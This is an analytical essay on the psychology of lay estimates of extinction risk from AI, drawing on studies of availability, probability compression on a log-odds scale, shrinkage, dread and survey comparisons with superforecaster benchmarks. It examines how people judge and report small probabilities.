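Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "availability" for judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Availability could explain compression if people recall a few examples of almost everything, however common it is. It could also explain why people overestimate some causes of death far more than others of similar frequency. Tornadoes and lightning killed roughly the same number of Americans, but people thought tornadoes killed at least five times as many.

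Lichtenstein and colleagues went through 184 issues of the local newspaper to see whether news coverage could explain the errors in people's estimates. The newspaper reported 278 deaths by homicide and 29 by suicide, although suicide was more common. It reported 36 deaths from tornadoes and none from diabetes. Across the causes, the number of deaths reported correlated at nearly 0.6 with the errors that remained after allowing for the general tendency to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. Dramatic causes may also arouse more dread, so the correlation doesn't prove that coverage raised the estimates.

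The researchers warned some participants about availability, telling them that publicity and vivid memories could mislead them, and asked them not to be influenced. These participants' answers were no better than those of people who got no warning.

Nobody can remember human extinction, but people can imagine it, and films about murderous machines make that easier. A future in which AI causes no disaster has fewer memorable scenes. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the biases they found might be even stronger for hazards without adequate statistics, such as nuclear waste disposal, but they didn't test this.

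The errors in the 1978 study give some idea of how much compression could explain. Whooping cough killed about 1 American in 14 million each year, which is close to the graduates' follow-up median for human extinction (1 in 15 million). People overestimated deaths from whooping cough by a factor of 3 to 11. The largest overestimate for any cause that killed people was for vitamin poisoning, by a factor of about 240. The graduates' percentage answer, 5%, was 750,000 times their later 1-in-X answer. People in the 1978 study were counting deaths and had a reference figure, so compression could be stronger on a percentage scale, but it would have to be several thousand times stronger to explain that gap.

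### Why decision weights are not beliefs

In economics, the best-known account of how people treat small probabilities is prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's theory of how people choose between gambles. It says that people act as if a small probability were larger than it is. In their 1992 version, a probability p receives the decision weight

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

For gambles with prizes, Tversky and Kahneman estimated c at 0.61. With that value, a stated probability of 0.1% gets a weight of about 1.4%. If we ignore the theory's separate adjustment for the value of money, a person would pay up to about $14 for a 0.1% chance of winning $1,000, although the average winnings are $1.

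Probability weighting by itself can't explain why someone would report a higher probability than she believes. The weight describes how much a possible prize influences her choice. Someone who pays $14 for the ticket still knows that the chance of winning is 0.1%, because the experimenter has told her, and would say so if asked. In an extinction survey, nobody tells the respondent the probability, and she isn't choosing between gambles. The formula gives 1% a weight of about 5.5%, and the XPT medians for extinction from any cause were 1% for superforecasters and 5% for graduates, but this doesn't show that the graduates believed 1% and reported its weight. Probability weighting might help explain why a person who thinks extinction very unlikely still wants the government to spend a lot on preventing it.

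Even if people did report weights, the formula would turn 1 in 15 million into only about 0.004%.

In experiments, however, people who learn about a gamble by trying it repeatedly instead of reading a description tend to choose as if rare outcomes mattered less than they should. One reason is that they may never have seen the rare outcome. Someone who tries a gamble 15 times, with a 1-in-20 chance of a large loss each time, has a 46% chance of never seeing the loss. But Christoph Ungemach and colleagues found that people still gave rare outcomes too little weight after seeing them as often as their probabilities implied, so this isn't the only reason.

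People have only ever experienced humanity surviving, so these experiments suggest that they would neglect the risk of extinction in daily life. Morris thinks they do neglect it until someone asks about it.

### Compression on a log-odds scale

Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney proposed a model in 2012 that applies to estimates as well as choices. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). With natural logarithms, 50% has log-odds of 0, 0.1% has log-odds of about −6.9, and one in a million about −13.8. On this scale, tiny probabilities that are almost indistinguishable as percentages are far apart. The model is

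reported log-odds = γ × true log-odds + (1 − γ) × log-odds of a fixed point

The fixed point is the one probability that people report accurately whatever the value of γ. If γ is 1, they report every probability accurately, and if γ is 0, they report the fixed point whatever the true probability is. If γ is between 0 and 1, their answers fall between the true probability and the fixed point.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the fixed point is 50%, whose log-odds are 0. The log-odds of 0.1% then halve from −6.9 to about −3.45, which is a probability of 3.1%. The table shows what people would report with this value of γ and two lower ones.

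| True probability | Reported if γ = 0.5 | Reported if γ = 0.4 | Reported if γ = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 29% | 40% |
| 1% | 9% | 14% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 6% | 22% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.4% | 8% |
| 1 in 15 million | 0.03% | 0.13% | 5% |

Turning 1 in 15 million into 5% requires a γ of about 0.18. Someone with that value would report a 1% chance as 30%, which is very strong compression.

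People's estimates of known quantities can show whether a γ of 0.18 is realistic. *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) cites a Gallup poll in which Americans estimated that over 20% of the population was lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when the true share seemed closer to 3%. With a fixed point of 50%, an estimate of 20% implies a γ of about 0.4.

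The 1978 estimates of deaths give similar values of γ. For rare events, γ is the slope of the logarithm of the estimate against the logarithm of the true frequency. The curves that Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted have an average slope of about 0.5 across all causes. For the rarest causes, those with 1 to 100 deaths a year, the slope is about 0.2 in one group of participants and 0.3 in the other.

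The lower of those slopes is close to 0.18, but the fixed point in that group was about 800 deaths a year, or roughly 1 American in 256,000, which is far below 50%. With γ at 0.18 and this fixed point, people would report 1 in 15 million as about 1 in 530,000. To report it as 5%, they would need to be almost as insensitive to the size of small probabilities as the 1978 participants were for rare causes of death, and also be drawn towards the middle of the percentage scale.

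The graduates' answers about AI make constant compression a less plausible explanation. With a γ of 0.18 and a fixed point of 50%, their 1-in-X medians for extinction caused by AI and extinction from any cause should become 4.4% and 5%, and many people would round both to 5%. The median percentages they gave were 2% and 5%, which are further apart than compression predicts. This is weak evidence because it rests on only two medians.

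Using a single γ for a whole sample is also a simplification. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* reports an experiment in which 22 people judged relative frequencies in a series of displays. Most overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, but a few did the reverse.

Zhang's laboratory later changed the model in *The bounded rationality of probability distortion*, giving the internal log-odds scale a limited range. If that is right, probabilities below some point may all feel equally small, so that one in a million feels the same as one in a billion.

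### Shrinkage when people are unsure

The log-odds equation describes compression but doesn't explain it. Landy and colleagues argue that compression can be a sensible response to poor information. Suppose you have hardly ever met a Cambodian American and are asked what share of the US population they make up. Your experience suggests a tiny share, but it is limited, and most groups that people ask about are larger, so you might raise your estimate. The true share is about 0.07%, so the adjustment would make your answer worse in this case, but it reduces errors on average across many groups. Statisticians make a similar adjustment, called shrinkage, when they move extreme results from small samples towards a typical value.

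In the log-odds equation, γ then measures how much weight people give to what they know about the particular case. The rest goes to the fixed point, which represents their prior expectation for such quantities. The less they know, the lower γ should be. Someone with no information and a prior of 50% would answer 50%.

Landy and colleagues tested this on two surveys. One asked 11,527 people in 14 countries how large groups such as immigrants, Muslims and the unemployed were in their own country. The other asked 38,339 people in 20 European countries what share of their country's population was born abroad. People overestimated small groups and underestimated large ones in 95 of 98 cases in the first survey and 19 of 20 in the second. After allowing for shrinkage, the typical error fell from 17 percentage points to 6 in the first survey and from 9 to 5 in the second.

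In the first survey, people in every country overestimated its share of immigrants, but most countries' estimates were lower than the model predicted for a group of that size. So hostility and media coverage, which commentators often blame, may not be needed to explain the overestimates. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate*, make a similar case about Americans' estimates of minority groups. Likewise, before concluding that a high estimate of extinction risk shows fear of AI, an analyst should check how much people overestimate equally unlikely events that don't frighten them.

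The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber tested the link with uncertainty more directly by asking people how sure they were of their own answers. Less confident people gave answers closer to an intermediate value, both when choosing between gambles and when estimating probabilities. If this is also true of extinction, people who think the risk is small but aren't sure of their number should give higher estimates than people who are sure. A survey could test this by adding one question about confidence.

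The reason for setting the prior for extinction at 50% is less clear. Landy and colleagues note that every group has a complement (immigrants and non-immigrants, for example), so the average share across all possible groups and their complements is exactly 50%. The probabilities of extinction and survival also average 50%. But a respondent who considered how often predictions of the end of the world have come true would choose a much lower prior. With a prior of 1%, shrinkage could not raise a belief of 1 in 15 million above 1%. Shrinkage can explain the graduates' 5% only if they based their prior on something other than that record, perhaps the scale.

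### Random error near zero

Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in 1994 that random error can produce much the same pattern without any pull towards the middle. Suppose five people hold the same belief, but their answers are off by −20, −10, 0, +10 and +20 percentage points. An answer can't be below 0% or above 100%, so anyone whose error would take them past one of those limits gives the limit itself.

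| Shared belief | The five answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0, 0, 1, 11, 21 | 6.6% | 1% |
| 50% | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 79, 89, 99, 100, 100 | 93.4% | 99% |

When everyone believes the probability is 1%, the mean answer is more than 6% because, as with misplaced decimal points, errors can lower an answer by at most one percentage point but can raise it by much more. When everyone believes it is exactly 0%, any error that changes an answer must raise it.

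The median stays at 1% because as many people err downwards as upwards. So random error of this kind can explain a high mean but not a high median. Shrinkage can explain both, because it moves nearly everyone's answer in the same direction. If all respondents have the same γ and the same fixed point, their answers stay in the same order as their beliefs, so the median answer is the median belief after shrinkage.

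Random error may explain some of the 11-point gap between the mean and the median in the 2023 survey of US adults, but it can't explain the median of 15%. If most people had believed 1% or less and erred equally in both directions, the median would have been no more than 1%.

Random error can still raise the median if each person has several conflicting impressions of the risk and averages them before answering. If everyone in the example had all five impressions in the first row, everyone would answer 6.6%, and the median would be 6.6%. The error would occur before people answered, and their answers would look the same as those produced by shrinkage.

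This makes some of the evidence for shrinkage hard to interpret. Landy and colleagues compared each group's true size with the mean estimate in each country, and random error could have raised the means for small groups even if the typical person was about right. The 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues is better evidence that the typical person overestimates rare events. Its results were essentially the same with medians as with geometric means, so a minority of extreme answers can't have caused the pattern.

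### Events that seem random and events that seem knowable

People also give less extreme probabilities when an outcome seems to depend on chance than when it seems like a fact they could find out. *Epistemic versus Aleatory Judgment Under Uncertainty* reports a study of 36 basketball fans, who estimated probabilities about playoff games, temperatures in US cities and which of two states was larger. They rated the games as the least knowable and state sizes as the most knowable. Their probabilities were on average 19 percentage points away from 50% for the games, 24 for temperatures and 28 for state sizes.

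A second study, with 205 people and 12 topics, found that answers tended to be further from 50% when a topic seemed more knowable (a correlation of 0.90). Nearly half of the answers about American football were exactly 50%, compared with 9% of those about geography.

People might know more about geography than about future games. To allow for this, the researchers also asked how strong each option was (how good each team was, for instance) and measured how much a given difference in strength changed the probability people gave. Among the basketball fans, the effect was about half as large for games as for the sizes of states. Halving the effect in log-odds is the same as setting γ to 0.5 with a fixed point of 50%, which turns 0.1% into 3.1%.

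When the researchers kept the task the same and changed only whether people thought of it as random or knowable, the difference was much smaller. Estimates were an average of 17 points from 50% among people led to think of the task as random, and 20 points among the others. The questions had two plausible answers, so we can't tell from them whether people would report a one-in-a-million probability as larger if the event seemed partly random.

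A respondent who thinks the outcome of AI depends on accidents and unpredictable decisions would probably see extinction as a matter of chance. One who thinks experts could in principle work out the answer would see it as more knowable. If the finding carries over to extinction, and both respondents have equally strong reasons to think extinction unlikely, the first will give the higher estimate.

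### Correcting an answer for compression

Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that correcting answers statistically might be the best way to deal with compression. A survey could ask respondents for percentages for several events of known probability, such as a person dying from lightning during their lifetime. An analyst could estimate γ and the fixed point from those answers, then use the log-odds equation in reverse to correct the same respondents' estimates of extinction.

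For very small probabilities, the correction depends heavily on γ. With a fixed point of 50%, an answer of 5% becomes about 1 in 360 if γ is 0.5, 1 in 1,600 if it is 0.4, and 1 in 15 million if it is 0.18. A few reference questions in a survey are unlikely to measure γ precisely enough to show which of these figures is right.

Researchers also can't check the result against a true value, as they can with deaths or the sizes of groups, because extinction has no known frequency. The "true log-odds" in the equation would have to be those of the respondent's own belief, which an analyst can only learn by asking in some other format. Calculating a γ of 0.18 from the graduates' two answers assumes that 1 in 15 million was their real belief, so the calculation can't be evidence that it was.

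A correction would also change answers that don't need it. If someone has read a lot about AI, thought carefully about percentages and settled on 5%, the correction would change her answer to 1 in 360. People's errors about lightning or botulism don't show that she is wrong about extinction or that she misreported her belief.

Of the causes in the 1978 study, smallpox was the closest to an event with no known frequency. No American had died of it since 1949, yet the two groups' average estimates were 88 and 37 deaths a year. The log-odds of zero are undefined, so the equation can't represent this error, and Lichtenstein and colleagues had to leave smallpox out when they fitted their curves. People may have been relying on old information, because smallpox had once killed many Americans, whereas nobody has such information about human extinction.

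## Separating dread from judged likelihood

Compression can raise estimates of any rare event, whether or not people fear it. Human extinction is also frightening, and that fear may lead respondents to give higher numbers. If so, two people who know the same facts about AI could give different probabilities just because one is more afraid.

Psychologists use the term "affect heuristic" for the use of feelings as a guide to judgement. A person consults her general feeling about a technology instead of weighing up what she knows about it. She judges it safe and useful if she likes it, and dangerous and useless if she dislikes it.

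### Experiments on feelings and judged risk

People rarely tolerate a technology that is both dangerous and useless, so we'd expect the riskier technologies in use to be more beneficial, if anything. Yet the more beneficial people rate something, the less risky they usually rate it. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposes that people base both ratings on the same feeling, and tests this in two experiments.

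In one study, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and pesticides, on seven-point scales. About half had only five seconds for each rating, which should have made them rely more on feelings. Finucane and colleagues calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings for each item across the students, and these correlations averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. But when they calculated a correlation for each student across the items, the averages were −0.45 and −0.33, a difference that could more easily be due to chance.

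In the other experiment, which had no time limit, 213 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, before and after reading a passage about either the risks or the benefits of each. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage didn't mention benefits. But only half of the passages changed the rating they were about in the intended direction. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and the opposite way 23% of the time.

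Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the US and the UK. The main result held up, and reading about a technology's benefits lowered its risk rating by about 0.6 points. However, reading that it had few benefits did not raise the risk rating. This second finding matters most for interpreting high extinction estimates. The experiment gives no reason to expect that people who think AI is useless will think it more dangerous, though they may dislike it.

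The experiments also don't show that feelings caused the changes. Efendić and colleagues point out that people may read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". Newswise reports that in another experiment by Efendić, with 143 people, risk judgements were more strongly connected to the recall of examples than to feelings.

A risk rating isn't a probability either, because it may also reflect how bad an accident would be. *Affect Risk and Decision Making* suggests that people also use feelings as a cue for probabilities, and a 1983 study by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gives better evidence for this. Their participants read a newspaper-style report of a death, then estimated how many people die of various causes each year. Reading the report raised their estimates even for unrelated causes. A story about a murder contains no information about deaths from disease, so the readers' mood is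 the most likely explanation.

Different bad feelings can also affect estimates differently. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues made some Americans feel afraid and others angry, then asked them about the chances of terrorism and other dangers. The frightened people gave higher estimates than the angry ones. If fear and anger affect estimates about AI in the same way, a respondent who is angry with AI companies might give a lower probability of extinction than one who is scared of their products.

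### Dread and unfamiliarity

In a 1987 review, Paul Slovic described two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, that account for much of the variation in how people see hazards. People score a hazard high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, deadly and potentially catastrophic, and high on unfamiliarity if it seems new, hard to observe and poorly understood. Nuclear power scores high on both, and bicycles score low.

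Judging from the definitions alone, extinction caused by AI would presumably score very high on dread, since it would kill nearly everyone and few people feel they have any control over it. Its score for unfamiliarity is harder to guess, because many people now use AI every day but nobody has seen it cause anything like extinction.

We can't infer what probability people have in mind from even a very high dread score. In a 1979 study by Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, students and members of the League of Women Voters rated nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, but gave it the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year. They thought far more people could die in a disastrous year, and that possibility seems to have affected their ratings more than the usual number of deaths did.

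### When people choose without regard to probability

Strong feelings can also affect a person's choices without changing the probability they believe. Someone may accept that a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening and still want as much protection as if the chance were one in a hundred.

*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) tested this with imagined prizes and penalties. When either prize was certain, most people chose $50 over a kiss from their favourite film star. When each prize had only a 1% chance, most chose the kiss. In another experiment, the typical person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical person would pay $1 and $18. The probability affected the amount much more when the possible loss was money.

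The kiss result has not replicated. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tried to replicate 28 published findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, giving each test to about half of its samples. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the kiss replication as a failure. The difference between the certain and uncertain prizes was small and opposite to the predicted direction.

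That replication didn't test the electric shock, which is more like extinction than a kiss is. In *Money does not stink*, people gambled with real unpleasant smells and with the amounts of money they would have paid to avoid those smells. They were less sensitive to probability when gambling with the smells. So the effect may be real for unpleasant outcomes, although a result about bad smells may not apply to something as severe as extinction.

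The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for when people focus on how bad an outcome is and give little thought to how likely it is. In a small study, he asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. Their offers for a risk ten times as large were much less than ten times as high.

Like probability weighting, probability neglect could explain why someone who gives a low estimate of the probability of extinction still wants strict regulation of AI, but not why anyone gives a high estimate. Researchers could test for neglect by checking whether support for regulation rises with the probability people report. If support is much the same at 0.1% and 20%, people may be neglecting probability, or they may have given numbers that don't reflect what they believe.

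### German ratings of a future in which AI destroys humanity

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 things AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 of them, chosen at random, for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and value. Value meant how positive or negative the outcome would be if it happened, so it is the closest of the four to a measure of feeling. The survey had no questions about dread or unfamiliarity.

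The table shows the average ratings for destroying humanity and three other bad outcomes. Brauner and colleagues converted their six-point scales to run from −100 to +100. On the likelihood scale, −100 means "will not happen" and +100 means "will happen", so the likelihood ratings are not probabilities.

| Within ten years, AI... | Likelihood (public) | Likelihood (experts) | Value (public) | Value (experts) |
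|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | −43 | −81 |
| considers humans as a threat | −12 | −47 | −43 | −78 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | −24 | −46 | −51 |
| leads to personal loneliness | +26 | −22 | −44 | −48 |

The public thought the destruction of humanity much more likely than the experts did, but rated it less negatively. (The paper's text describes the public as more negative, which contradicts its own averages.) If stronger feelings explained the public's higher estimates, we'd expect the public to have rated the outcome more negatively than the experts did.

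The public also gave all four outcomes nearly the same value rating, but gave them likelihood ratings that differed by up to 46 points. So people evidently didn't judge how likely each outcome was only by how bad it would be. They had some idea that AI is more likely to make people lonely than to wipe out humanity.

But the value ratings are strange, because members of the public rated the misuse of AI by criminals (−66) as considerably worse than the destruction of humanity (−43). We'd get an average of −43 if 43% of people chose the most negative answer and the rest answered at random. That much carelessness is unlikely, because the researchers had removed people who rushed or failed an attention check. A reluctance to use the ends of the scale would also pull the average toward the middle. It would do the same to the public's likelihood ratings, which may explain part of the gap with the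 experts. The expert averages are uncertain too, because only about 25 experts would have rated any one outcome.

Brauner and colleagues also compared each person's average ratings. Among the public, risk and value correlated at −0.75, as the affect heuristic predicts, but likelihood and value correlated at only 0.04. Likelihood and risk correlated at 0.21, so one accounts for about 4% of the variance in the other.

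Feelings may affect judged likelihood as well as judged risk, but each person's average likelihood rating could hide the effect because it covers both good and bad outcomes. Suppose a man who fears AI overestimates the chance that it destroys humanity and underestimates the chance that it improves our health. The two errors could cancel out, leaving his average the same as anyone else's. The data are public, and roughly 230 members of the public would have rated the destruction of humanity, so a researcher could calculate the correlation between feelings and judged likelihood for that outcome alone.

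### Showing people warnings about AI

Researchers can also show people alarming material about AI and see whether their answers change. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, others read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

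The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the third experiment found a rise of 0.31, but this was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. The study's main question was whether the headlines reduced concern about immediate harms, and they didn't do so consistently.

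The capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so it had the same ambiguity between *will* and *could* as the Politico poll. Hoes and Gilardi recognised that the question might mix likelihood with impact, and later asked about each separately. The main text of their article gives no estimate of how much the existential headlines changed the judged likelihood of existential outcomes, so we can't conclude from it that warnings raise the probability people give for extinction.

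Participants in the third experiment rated the impact of existential outcomes about the same as that of immediate harms. As in Germany, people gave surprisingly mild ratings to an outcome that would be worse than almost anything else on the list. Perhaps they didn't picture it in enough detail to dread it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that describing AI as if it were a person may make speculative dangers more vivid, but calls for research on whether it does.

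The audience's mean estimate rose by about 6 percentage points after Nate Soares's talk at Harvard in March 2026. Without a comparison group, we can't be sure the talk caused the rise. Even if it did, Soares gave arguments as well as a frightening conclusion, so a listener could have become more afraid because the arguments convinced her. Someone who read the headlines could likewise have become more afraid because she took them as evidence that experts are worried.

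### An experiment to separate fear from belief

If a survey finds that the most frightened people give the highest probabilities of extinction, fear may have raised their estimates. High estimates could also cause fear, since anyone who believes there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone has a good reason to be afraid. Something else, such as distrust of AI companies, could raise both.

A researcher could try to separate dread from judged likelihood by randomly assigning people to three groups. The first would watch a dull film clip. The second would watch a frightening clip unrelated to AI, such as a climber hanging from a cliff. The third would watch the dull clip and then read a calm summary of why some forecasters think extinction from AI is very unlikely. Everyone would then rate how afraid they were and estimate the chance of human extinction as a percentage. Half would rate their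 fear first and half would give the percentage first, because naming a high number might itself be frightening.

If fear raises estimates, the group that saw the climber should give higher percentages than the group that saw only the dull clip, even though the climber is no evidence about AI. If belief causes fear, the group that read the summary should give lower percentages and also be less afraid of AI. Both could happen, so the researcher would need to compare the sizes of the effects.

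Suppose that in an ordinary survey, each extra point of fear on a ten-point scale goes with an estimate 5 percentage points higher. Suppose also that in the experiment, the frightening clip raises fear by an average of 1.5 points and the mean estimate by 3 percentage points, or 2 percentage points per point of fear. The effect of fear on estimates would then explain about two-fifths of the relationship in the survey. The rest would arise because believing extinction is likely makes people afraid, or because other factors influence both fear and estimates. This assumes that the clip changes estimates only by frightening people, and that fear for a climber affects estimates in the same way as fear of AI.

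The experiment would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, if individual estimates had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The researcher should also check how many people in each group answered exactly 50%, because a gripping film might distract people from the question and lead more of them to say "fifty-fifty".

She could test for probability neglect at the same time. After people gave their own estimates, she would ask them to imagine that scientists had established the chance of extinction from AI, at 1 in 100 for half of them and 1 in a million for the other half, and to say how much extra tax they would pay to remove it. If the frightening clip narrowed the gap between the two groups' amounts but left people's own estimates unchanged, fear would be affecting what they want done about extinction but not how likely they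 think it is.

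## Comparing AI with nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids

Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 15% might also say 15% for nuclear war and 15% for an asteroid. If so, her answer probably reflects how she uses percentages, or general pessimism about the future, more than her view of AI. Researchers can check this by surveying the same people about several causes of extinction in the same format.

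The check works best if at least one cause has a probability that doesn't depend on opinion. Asteroids come closest, because the Moon preserves a record of past impacts. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (Stern, 2023) describes how Jean-Marc Salotti used that record to estimate the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* gives probabilities for many threats to humanity, put the asteroid risk at 1 in 1 million. Some of this difference presumably comes from different assumptions about how large an asteroid would have to be to kill everyone, which can't be determined from craters.

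The disagreement between Ord's and Salotti's estimates hardly matters for checking lay answers. An answer of 1% for asteroids is 10,000 times Ord's figure and 3 million times Salotti's. A respondent who gives that answer is using 1% for something that practically never happens, so we shouldn't read much into it if she then says 2% for AI.

### Lay estimates by cause

More surveys have asked about extinction in general than about several separate causes. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports a July 2018 online survey in which 395 Americans typed the percentage chance of human extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years. The survey followed up work by Spencer Greenberg, who in 2017 had asked several online samples about the next 50 years, and by Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who in 2013 had asked 2,073 people in four English-speaking countries about the next 100 years. The nuclear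 figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*.

| Cause of extinction | Horizon | Sample | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 50 years | Greenberg's samples, 2017 | 0.00001% to 1% | 11% to 18% |
| Any | 50 years | 395 US adults, 2018 | 1% | 8% |
| Any | 100 years | 395 US adults, 2018 | 5% | 16% |
| Any | 500 years | 395 US adults, 2018 | 20% | 29% |
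| Any | 2100 | XPT graduates, 2022 | 5% | – |
| Nuclear weapons | 2030 | 478 XPT graduates, 2022 | 1% | – |
| Nuclear weapons | 2050 | 478 XPT graduates, 2022 | 1% | – |
| Nuclear weapons | 2100 | 478 XPT graduates, 2022 | 2% | – |
| AI | 2100 | XPT graduates, 2022 | 2% | – |
| AI | 2100 | 2,407 US adults, 2023 | 15% | 26% |

The table has no rows for pandemics or asteroids. Researchers seem mostly to have asked the public to rank those threats, without asking for a percentage.

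The 2018 medians are surprisingly close to what a constant risk would produce. A constant risk of 5% over 100 years would be about 2.5% over 50 years and 23% over 500, and the medians were 1% and 20%. Respondents answered all three questions, so they could adjust one answer to suit another. The graduates' nuclear medians fit a constant risk less well. A risk that reaches 2% by 2100 would be only about 0.2% by 2030, but the median was 1%. Many of the graduates may have used 1% as the smallest answer worth giving. In 2018, only 4% of respondents gave an answer between 0% and 1% for the next 100 years, while 20% typed 0 and 12% typed 1.

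Greenberg's results are a reason to be cautious about comparing causes across surveys. Two of his samples, each of more than 200 people, answered the same question, but the median was 1% in one and 0.00001% in the other (the write-up also gives the lower figure as 0.0001%). He offered 18 options, six of them below 1%. Randle and Eckersley's lowest option was 1 in 100, which they labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and 24% of their respondents chose 50% or more. In 2018, when people typed their own number for the same period, 13% gave 50% or more.

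Greenberg asked about humans "going extinct", and Randle and Eckersley about humans being "wiped out". The 2018 survey used each phrase with different respondents and found no significant difference. So this difference in wording probably doesn't explain the gap between the earlier results.

The 2018 survey also asked people how confident they were in each estimate, on a slider from 0 ("I have no idea") to 100 ("I am totally sure"). Median confidence was 80 for the 50-year estimate, 65 for 100 years and 57 for 500 years, and the most common answer for all three periods was 100. Such high confidence is odd, because 49 respondents said afterwards, without being asked, that they rarely or never think about extinction. A good explanation, from a commenter on the study, is that someone who types 1%, the lowest number available, may say she is very confident because she is sure that extinction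 is very unlikely, even if the number itself is far too high.

### Dividing lay answers by a benchmark

The XPT allows a comparison within one survey. The next table shows the graduates' median for each event divided by the superforecasters' median. Catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event | Superforecasters | Graduates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
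| Nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people by 2030 | 4% | 7% | 1.75 |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | 10% | 2.5 |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2050 | 1.83% | 6% | 3.3 |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2030 | 0.5% | 4% | 8 |
| **Extinction caused by AI by 2100** | **0.38%** | **2%** | **5** |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons by 2100 | 0.074% | 2% | 27 |
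| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons by 2050 | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons by 2030 | 0.001% | 1% | 1,000 |

The ratio for extinction by 2100 is 27 for nuclear weapons and 5 for AI. An analyst who expected the same ratio across risks would conclude that the graduates exaggerate the nuclear risk much more than the AI risk.

But the ratio isn't constant even for nuclear weapons. It rises from less than 2 to 1,000 as the superforecasters' estimate falls, which is the pattern compression produces. AI should therefore be compared with events that the superforecasters consider about equally unlikely. The closest are nuclear catastrophe by 2030 (0.5%, with a ratio of 8) and nuclear extinction by 2100 (0.074%, with a ratio of 27). A smooth curve through those two points gives a ratio of nine or ten at 0.38%, the superforecasters' estimate for AI. The actual ratio for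 AI is about half that, so these medians are not evidence that the graduates singled AI out.

Comparing the graduates with domain experts leads to the same conclusion. The experts also thought extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons, while the graduates' median estimate was the same for both.

Beliefs about nuclear war, as well as the scale, may explain part of the nuclear gap. The graduates' median probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 was 4%, more than half their 7% median for a nuclear weapon killing 1,000 people by then. The superforecasters' median for a catastrophe was an eighth of their median for such an attack. Many graduates may believe that a nuclear attack would probably escalate until a large part of humanity was dead. They may also believe that a full nuclear war would leave no survivors. The XPT forecasters doubted this, because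 a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and some people live on isolated Pacific islands or in the Arctic. A respondent who has never considered those people could give a high answer even if they used percentages correctly.

The 15% from the 2023 survey of US adults is nearly 40 times the superforecasters' figure for AI and far above the curve. This might be because Americans single out AI, or because this sample gives high numbers for every cause. We can't tell which without the same respondents' percentages for other causes.

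### Why most benchmarks are judgements

The ratios are only as good as the superforecasters' estimates, and nobody knows the true probability of nuclear extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the XPT forecasters disagreed about how often nuclear catastrophes had happened in the past. The most common answer was never, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki didn't kill a tenth of humanity. Others counted any hostile use of nuclear weapons, which gave one or two events in 77 years. One team noted that this choice could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. To estimate the chance that a nuclear war would cause extinction, forecasters also had to decide how bad a nuclear winter would be, and nobody has tested the models of nuclear winter.

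Skilled forecasters' estimates aren't always consistent either. In *Can humanity achieve century nuclear peace*, 41 superforecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045 at 1%. The XPT superforecasters had put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 at 1.83%, even though such a catastrophe would kill about 800 million people and should therefore be less likely. The XPT's later deadline can't explain much of the discrepancy. The two studies used different groups, but estimates that vary with the group are only a rough benchmark.

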